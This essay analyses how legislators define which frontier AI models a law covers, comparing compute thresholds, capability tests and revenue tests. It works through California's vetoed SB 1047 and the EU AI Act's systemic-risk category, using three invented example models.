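# Unclear Standards for Restricting Advanced AI Models, and Their Effects on Legislators, Regulators and Developers

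## What a standard for restricting AI models has to settle

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical values, called parameters, which a developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Many AI laws concern how people use such programs, for instance in hiring or lending. Since 2023 governments have also written laws and orders aimed at the models themselves, but only at the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually called frontier models. These rules respond to fears that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. By August 2026 three US states and the European Union had statutes of this kind, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and members of the House of Representatives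 had drafted a federal one.

All these measures must define which models they cover, because nobody can obey or enforce a law without knowing what it applies to. Legislators have found this hard to do. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, writes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that when companies can't tell whether a law covers them, some do more than it requires out of caution, while others unintentionally do less and are punished. This uncertainty also harms the public by weakening its protection and increasing litigation over who is covered.

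### Four questions

Anyone drafting a restriction on AI models has to specify who or what it covers, what it requires, who decides whether it applies, and when a developer can find out.

A standard can apply to models, companies or both. California's current law defines a frontier model by the size of its training run and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Duties can range from publishing a safety policy to holding back a release. Stricter duties need a more precise definition of who and what is covered, because a company that launches a product in the mistaken belief that it's allowed to could lose the product, whereas filing an unnecessary report only takes some staff time.

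The main candidates for setting the standard are a legislature and an agency. Statutes are slow to pass and change, but they have more democratic legitimacy and withstand legal challenges that could overturn an agency's regulation. Agencies know the subject better and can revise a numerical threshold without a new vote in the legislature. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* favours neither outright and points to a common combination in which the statute sets a broad definition and an agency fills in and updates the technical detail.

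A standard has to settle when developers can tell whether it covers their model. Training a model of the size that US laws target cost more than $100 million in 2024, so a developer who learns afterwards that the model is covered has already spent the money. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, proposes that developers should be able to predict coverage before a training run ends. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) applies this test to a federal review of new models that uses secret criteria.

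### The criteria in use

Five kinds of criterion appear in current laws, orders and proposals. They differ most in how early a developer can apply them.

| Criterion | What it looks at | When a developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations in training; US state laws use 10^26, the EU 10^25 | Before training, by estimate |
| Tested capability | What the model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws | After training, once someone has run the tests |
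| Company revenue or spending | The size of the developer, or the cost of the training run | Before training, from the accounts |
| Named models | Whether a government order or letter lists this model | When the order arrives |
| Size of possible harm | Whether the model could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage | Often not with confidence, even after release |

Training compute has been the favoured measure because developers can measure it and regulators can check it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called it the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Under this approach, regulators use compute to decide which models to examine and other evidence to decide what to do next. De Mooy likewise calls compute a screen and denies that it defines risk. Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers use capability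 as a proxy. Capability is in turn hard to measure before a model exists, so they use compute as a proxy for it, and each substitution adds some error.

Drafters often combine criteria, and whether they join them with "or" or "and" greatly affects which models the law covers. A law that covers models above a compute threshold *or* a capability threshold also covers capable models trained with less compute. If models must exceed both a compute threshold *and* a cost threshold, the law exempts those that were cheap to train, however capable they are.

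### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe this choice as one between rules and standards, using "standard" more narrowly than in everyday speech. A rule fixes its content in advance, such as "do not drive above 55 miles an hour." A standard leaves its content to whoever judges the conduct later, such as "do not drive at an excessive speed." *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic treatment, examines what each form costs and who bears the cost.

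Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to find out in advance what speed is safe on each road. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what speed a court would call excessive, and each court has to decide that for the case in front of it. People are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is, so conduct tends to follow a rule more closely than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted.

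A detailed rule is worth writing when millions of people do the same thing every day, because it settles the question once for all of them. If the conduct is rare and each instance differs from the last, the rule can take a lot of work to prepare and then never apply. Training frontier models seems to be rare in this sense, since only a handful of companies do it and they release a few such models a year. The technology also changes so quickly that a numerical threshold chosen this year may cover the wrong models next year.

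Another reason to prefer a standard is that it is harder to evade than a fixed line. A developer who knows the exact compute threshold can plan a training run to finish just under it, which De Mooy lists among the weaknesses of such thresholds. A duty to take "reasonable care" sets no exact limit to stay under. Tax law has the same problem with fixed lines, and often supplements them with a vaguer rule against transactions that exist only to avoid tax.

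The risk of irreversible harm is an argument against relying on a standard. Courts give a standard its content by judging past conduct. That works tolerably for speeding, where courts see many cases and each does limited damage, but badly for a catastrophe, because the first judgment about what care was reasonable would come after the event the law was meant to prevent. The conduct at issue in frontier AI is rare and changeable enough to favour a standard, but the stakes are high enough that developers need to know their duties before they act.

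Kaplow also distinguished whether a law gets its content before or after the conduct from how complex the law is, which people tend to confuse. A rule set in advance can be complex, such as a list of forty test scores with a limit for each. When a single number restricts harmless models and misses dangerous ones, the problem is probably that it is too simple. A more complex rule might do better and still give advance notice, but it would mean more work for the drafter and for everyone who has to apply it.

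### Four things "unclear" can mean

Complaints that an AI law is unclear cover four different faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Vague wording can make it unclear which models a standard covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", and models that someone could easily modify to reach such levels. Two engineers could read that definition in good faith and disagree about whether it covers a particular model. Guidance, examples and numerical thresholds help. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a compute threshold could clarify the scope of proposals that refer only to "advanced systems".

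*A secret criterion.* The government may have a precise test that the companies subject to it can't see. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves its threshold to a classified process. The remedy is to disclose the test, at least in part. For decades, as De Mooy notes, the government has published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

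A law may leave its criterion undecided by assigning the definition to an agency that has not yet written it. Developers then cannot learn the criterion, even through a leak or lawsuit, because it does not exist. An interim definition solves most of the problem. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for its reporting requirement and applied a threshold of 10^26 operations in the meantime.

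A law can state clearly which models it covers and still cover the wrong ones. According to the Center for Data Innovation, developers of harmless models then pay for audits and reports, while risky models escape the rules meant for them. Making the numerical threshold more precise would not help, because it is already precise.

A government that replaces a vague phrase with a compute figure may also trade the first fault for the fourth. In Kaplow's terms, a secret numerical threshold takes as much work to develop as a public rule but guides developers no better than a standard, and perhaps worse, since they can't even reason from its wording. Defenders of secrecy can answer that nobody can design a model to stay just under a threshold they don't know, and that a published cyber test might show adversaries which capabilities the government fears. De Mooy partly agrees. She would keep some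 of the technical detail classified but publish the categories of capability that trigger a review.

### What the US Constitution requires

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts can refuse to apply a law that doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids or doesn't give officials enough guidance to keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court considers guidance to officials the more important requirement, and that vagueness challenges are hard to win. In one of its examples, a ban on substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs failed against particular defendants because scientists disagreed about whether their substance was similar. A law covering any model "as capable as" some reference model might have the same problem if experts disagreed about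 how to compare them. But courts are more lenient with business regulation and civil penalties than with criminal law or limits on speech, a difference Rice examines in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licence requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, even though the village's own officials were confused about which items it covered. The Court added that in economic regulation, later administrative rules will often clarify an uncertain standard. A frontier-AI law that imposes civil fines on large companies would probably survive a vagueness challenge, even with fairly loose wording.

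A separate doctrine limits how much Congress can delegate. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let an agency work out the details only if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and boundaries on the agency's authority. In the leading recent case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a statute that lets the telecommunications regulator decide how much carriers must pay into a subsidy fund, with no numerical cap. Congress had described the subsidised services as "evolving", which the Court accepted because the statute fixed the criteria for choosing them. An AI law that told an agency to keep a threshold current, for stated purposes, would seem to meet this test comfortably. The Court repeated that the statute must let courts and the public check whether the agency has followed the law,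 and a classified threshold makes that check harder. Still, the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), counts only two statutes that the Court has ever struck down on this ground, both in 1935. Claims of power under old statutes are more open to challenge. In February 2026, the Court held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs, as described in Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far that ruling reaches. Such claims can also be challenged under the major questions doctrine, by which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that this doctrine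 looks weaker after the case.

### Estimating training compute

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For today's language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. N counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out smaller computations and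 failed runs, but a developer can use it to estimate training compute before buying any computer time.

### Three example models

Three invented models show how different definitions sort real cases.

| Model | Maker | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A large developer | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| B, distilled from A | A small company | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
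| C, fine-tuned from A | Another company | 500 billion | A's, plus further data | A's, plus 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

Model A is the case legislators have in mind. Its compute is 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26, a little over the 10^26 threshold. Its developer could have calculated this before training.

Model B is made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The small company gives A questions and texts and trains B on its answers. B can learn to do much of what A does at a fraction of the cost. B's own training run used about a nineteenth of A's compute, which is below both the American and European thresholds, and its maker is too small to meet a revenue test. Only a criterion based on B's capabilities or origin would cover it.

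Even B's figure depends on what a law counts. A used roughly two operations per active parameter to generate each token of B's training data. If A generated all 15 trillion tokens, it used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute of B's own training. A law that counted this compute would put B at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but still far below the American one.

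Model C comes from fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on new data, usually to make it better at a particular kind of work. Most fine-tuning is tiny next to the original training, but C's took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, equal to about 6.7 trillion extra tokens. The two runs total 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts C over the American line, but the second company's share is one seventh of that, well under the line. A law therefore has to specify whose compute counts. If it adds the runs together, the second company could have the full duties of a frontier developer, but if it counts only the new training, that company could have no duties at all, even if C is more dangerous than A. The size of the second run also doesn't settle how dangerous C is, because, as De Mooy warns, fine-tuning that uses very little compute can also change what a model can do.

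## California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of trade associations against it. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

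No developer had to comply with SB 1047, and no court interpreted it. But legislators publicly rewrote its definitions several times, and their staff explained in writing which terms they found unclear and why.

### Which models the bill covered

The March 2024 version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that Executive Order 14110 used for its reporting requirement. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations on "benchmarks commonly used" for such models. The second test was meant to keep the law useful as developers learned to train more capable models with less compute.

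CalChamber complained that nobody could tell what this second test meant in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, also found that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify it. By June the performance test was gone, and the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

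The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept both conditions. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers were to calculate the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. They could therefore have known before training a model whether the bill would cover it, which would not have been possible under the performance test.

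SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so the amount of compute needed for coverage would have risen as computing got cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach that cost.

Legislators tried to keep the definition current by letting an agency revise it from 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, or one trained with 10^26 harmless. But the agency could change only the compute thresholds, because the dollar amounts were fixed apart from inflation. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a 10^25 model costs $10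 million, too little to be covered wherever the agency set the compute threshold. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law easily but would have had trouble widening it.

The bill's early versions would have created a new body for this kind of work, the Frontier Model Division, which would also have issued guidance and reviewed developers' safety certificates. In June the Assembly committee put the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and gave the Division the power to revise the thresholds. Committee member Jacqui Irwin doubted that the state could hire enough experts to staff it. The final text dropped the Division. The existing Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations and guidance, and developers would have sent their compliance statements to the state's attorney general. The final text kept the Board and expanded it to nine members, whose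 main role would have been to approve what the agency wrote.

### "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk"

The final text required the developer of a covered model to write and publish a safety protocol before training, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties were fairly definite, and people argued mostly about how safe the model had to be. The developer would have had to take "reasonable care" to keep the model from posing an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not have released it if such a risk remained.

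The June version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model would pose no unreasonable risk. A later version required "reasonable care" instead, which helped developers because a company can control how carefully it works but can't guarantee the result. However, the ban on release still depended on the risk itself, so a developer that had tested its model with great care could still have broken the law if a court later judged the remaining risk unreasonable.

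In its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators in late August, CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't entirely rule out that someone would later use it to cause a critical harm. The answer seems to be yes, since a ban on unreasonable risks implies that some risks are reasonable. But the bill didn't specify how much risk was too much, which developers needed to know.

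The sponsors replied that reasonable care was a standard from ordinary tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. California's Civil Code already makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take ordinary care, and courts apply that test every day. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, told the Assembly committee on 18 June that the bill would clarify developers' duty of care by building on existing tort law, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Wiener added that anyone who releases a model can already be sued if someone else does something terrible with it. His bill gave only the attorney general a new right to sue.

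This is a good answer to the complaint that the bill would expose developers to lawsuits for the first time. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know what the duty requires, because courts had no past AI catastrophes to help them work that out. Wiener conceded that the existing law was "probably a little unsettled." The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also accepted that reasonableness was a common standard in tort law, but worried that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and duties that people would struggle to interpret them.

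The final text gave courts four things to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

These four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive," so a developer who did well on all of them could still lose. The comparison with other developers would have given companies a concrete benchmark, but there were so few frontier developers that they would largely have set the standard for one another. State guidance would also have helped, but the agency would have had until January 2027 to issue it, a year after developers would first have become liable for penalties.

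### Critical harm

The final text defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A last category covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The text set no number for "mass casualties."

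Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said in June that nobody had complained to her about this definition. In August CalChamber objected that it was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Such a campaign could have qualified only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had pointed out in April that developers would find it extremely hard to judge in preliminary testing whether a model could do that much damage. A test can show that a model can break into a certain kind of system, but the damage also depends on who uses the model and what they attack.

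The bill also had to exclude harms that a model contributed little to. An early version counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this test might exempt a robot that stabbed several people, since its creator could have used a knife instead. The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

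### Shutdown and other people's copies

The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. This alarmed people who work with open-weight models, because developers publish the parameters of these models for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The version in print in early June tried to exempt some of these copies with a clause about how their licences had been granted, but CalChamber called the clause "unnecessarily difficult to interpret." Assembly staff rewrote it, and the final text limited the shutdown requirement to models that the developer controlled.

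CalChamber's Ronak Daylami still objected at the hearing that the shutdown duty wasn't limited to dangerous uses of a model. But the bill required only that developers be able to shut a model down, and let them specify in their own protocols when they would do so. This dispute seems to have been mostly settled by August.

Responsibility for derivatives was harder to settle. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy, a modified copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives posed no unreasonable risk, even if other people had made and were running them. CalChamber compared this to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around it, and said developers would be "automatically" liable. That was an overstatement, because Wiener had refused to include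 strict liability, under which a developer would pay however careful it had been, and the final text covered only harms that the developer's own actions had materially enabled.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised the objection more carefully. Under the bill, another company would have become responsible for a model only after fine-tuning it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. Until then, the original developer would have been responsible for the effects of other people's fine-tuning, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible." OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens.

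A company that keeps its parameters private can restrict how customers fine-tune its model. An open-weight developer gives up that control on release, so it could reasonably wonder whether any release of a covered model would count as careful. The bill left this unclear. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, so a developer couldn't have protected itself with a licence.

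### How well legislators understood the terms

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. That is weak evidence that senators understood it, because the version that reached the Assembly committee in June had several basic faults. It exempted derivatives from most duties and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a developer could have escaped those duties by copying its own model onto different hardware. The definition of "developer" excluded computing clusters, so it was unclear whether a company that trained a model on its own cluster was a developer. The bill also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which staff thought might only require them to try not to release it.

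The two houses' staffs also disagreed about the meaning of a central provision, which let developers avoid many of the duties by determining, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Senate staff replied that developers only had to determine *whether* they could rule out such capabilities, and could train the model under safeguards if they couldn't. The Assembly staff found the provision confusing and removed it.

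Bauer-Kahan, a former regulatory lawyer, told the June hearing that her committee had wanted a bill people could understand and follow. The committee's vice chair, Joe Patterson, said he had not had time to absorb the amendments or hear from everyone they affected. He also asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits against developers, and Wiener said it would not.

Wiener described the bill as narrower than it was. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, he said that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and that a developer who had done the safety evaluation was protected. The version before the committee also allowed lawsuits over an imminent threat to public safety, and it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had evaluated it. If the bill's author could misdescribe these provisions, other legislators probably had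 only a general idea of them.

The August amendments made the bill clearer, and even opponents agreed. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

### Models A, B and C under the final text

Suppose that 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Model A, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have cost $120 million to train. It would have met both tests for coverage under the bill, and a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost its developer up to 10 percent of that sum, or $12 million. If cloud prices had been a fifth lower when training began, Model A would have cost $96 million and the bill would not have covered it.

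Model B, distilled from A for about $6 million, falls far below both thresholds. It also isn't a derivative of A, because its maker trained a separate model on A's answers rather than copying A. B's maker would therefore have had no duties under the bill, however dangerous B was. A's developer might have been held responsible for a catastrophe involving B if a court decided that A had "materially enabled" it, but it is unclear from the text whether supplying training data is enough. The March performance test might have covered B, although it also depended partly on compute.

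The second company's fine-tuning of model C took 2 × 10^25 operations and cost $20 million. The company has no duties because it used fewer than the 3 × 10^25 operations at which it would count as a developer. C counts as a derivative of A, and A's developer has to take reasonable care over it. The second company would have become responsible for C if it had fine-tuned it on 10 trillion tokens instead of 6.7 trillion.

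The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the clause leaves out nearly all fine-tuned copies, including the cheap ones that had worried the Assembly staff. Fine-tuning A on 200,000 tokens, for example, takes about 6 × 10^17 operations and costs about 60 cents. A court might have read the clause more broadly, because the bill called for liberal construction and separately required developers to assess the risks of later modifications. But developers could not have been sure from the definition whether cheaper fine-tuned copies were covered.

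### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to what the bill targeted and did not complain that developers couldn't tell what it required. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict requirements to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. CalChamber had made much the same argument since April, calling the definition both too broad and too narrow.

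Governor Newsom was right that a size test misses models like B. But his veto left B as unregulated as before, and it also left A unregulated, which the bill would have covered. To cover B, the bill needed some test of capability, and legislators had removed the one they had because nobody could say what it meant. Removing it made the bill less vague but more vulnerable to the objection Newsom gave when he vetoed it.

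His point about harmless large models is weaker. Compute and cost decided only which developers had to test their models, and the ban on release depended on the remaining risk. The developer of a harmless large model would have had to do some testing, audits and paperwork. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, told the June hearing that such testing took a matter of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. That is a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run, though it excludes audits and legal risk.

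Judging a system's risk by where people use it makes sense for hiring or lending, where a particular decision causes the harm. It works less well for catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot. A developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model also can't know every setting in which people will use it.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, and accepted that California might have to regulate alone. But he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener responded that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers," Legal Dive reported. Newsom then convened a working group to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer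 Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025.

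## The European Union's category of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. Most of the Act concerns how people use AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models themselves. That chapter places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office, which gained the power to investigate and fine developers a year later.

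The EU uses the kind of loose performance test that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047, but adds a compute threshold that determines who has to prove what.

### How a model enters the category

A general-purpose model belongs to the category if it has "high-impact capabilities," which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models." This is a standard in Kaplow's sense. It is vague because it doesn't specify which models are the most advanced, or whether a model that leads in mathematics but trails in coding matches them.

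Article 51 makes the test easier to use by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve computers long before they train a large model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the compute it actually uses.

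A developer that thinks the presumption is wrong can submit arguments with its notification. Usually it would try to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The developer bears the burden of proof. It can't argue that good safeguards take a powerful model out of the category, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of fulfilling the duties. The Commission must let the developer respond to a draft decision before rejecting the arguments, and must give reasons for the rejection. The duties still apply while the Commission decides, and the guidelines set no deadline for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the category, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

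The Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the outcome depends on when it compares the models. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. That is nearly four times the threshold, and the model was among the best available when Meta released it in 2024. If a new model only matched it in late 2026, the developer would have a strong case for taking the new model out of the category.

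The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including capability evaluations, the number of users, how easily the model scales and which tools it can use, according to the Commission's published questions and answers. The duties then start when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify it as required. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the developer may owe a fine.

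That leaves a gap for very efficient models. Article 51, read literally, puts a model in the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even if its training used less than 10^25 operations and the Commission has not designated it. But under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on compute. The developer of an efficient model could therefore have duties without any notification, and would have to judge for itself whether its model matched the best models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the capability test under the label "Compute threshold condition," which suggests that officials mostly think of the test as an amount of compute. In practice, they would probably designate such a model before trying to punish its developer.

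### What the guidelines added

The 2025 guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

The Act did not make clear which models are "general-purpose". The Commission's indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. The higher figure is still only a guide. For example, the Commission would not consider a model trained with 10^24 operations general-purpose if transcribing speech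 is all it does well.

Under the guidelines, a developer generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities towards the 10^25 threshold. If it uses one model to generate training data for another and that data isn't publicly accessible, it must include the compute used to generate the data, even any it later discarded. It can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and the original training of a model that it distils from. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

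The Act doesn't settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's attempt to fill this gap with guidelines. Under the guidelines, the modifying company takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original is in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the modifying company must notify the Commission.

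The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute with a large model than with a small one. A fixed number would have covered light changes to the biggest models and missed heavy changes to small ones. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the test so far. Because the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, a company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute can't be certain that staying under a third protects it.

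If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the guidelines replace the fraction with a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

### Numbers with judgements behind them

Nearly every number in the scheme stands in for a looser test that can override it.

| Question | Fixed rule | Standard behind it |
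|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | More than 10^23 operations, plus certain kinds of output | Whether it competently performs a wide range of tasks |
| Does it have systemic risk? | More than 10^25 operations | Whether it matches the most advanced models |
| Is a modifying company responsible? | More than a third of the original compute | Whether the model has changed significantly |
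| Can the Commission add a model below the line? | None | Whether its capabilities or impact are equivalent, under Annex XIII |
| Must the Commission change the 10^25 line? | None | Whether this is "necessary" to reflect the state of the art |

This arrangement gives most developers early notice without making the threshold final. SB 1047 had no way to exempt a harmless model that crossed its thresholds or to add a dangerous one that didn't. The EU can do both, but exemption works better because a developer whose harmless model is above the threshold knows it and has every reason to object. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no such reason to come forward, so the Commission or its experts have to find the model themselves.

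### What counts as systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk too broadly for a developer to design a set of tests from the definition. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole."

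The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the Act, is more concrete. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it narrows systemic risk to four kinds: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The list isn't quite fixed, because when enforcement began, the Commission named these four and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The four categories also don't specify how much of each risk is acceptable, which was the main unanswered question about "unreasonable risk" in California.

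*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. For companies that signed, the Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine in light of what they have done under it. The Code is voluntary, but it has become the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. They have to show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

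Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance, however. Only formal technical standards, which the EU calls harmonised standards, can create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties. The guidelines describe the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist.

### Models A, B and C under the Act

Model A was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the threshold of 10^25. Its developer would have had to notify the Commission before training finished. If A is among the best models of its time, the developer would have no grounds to contest its classification as a model with systemic risk.

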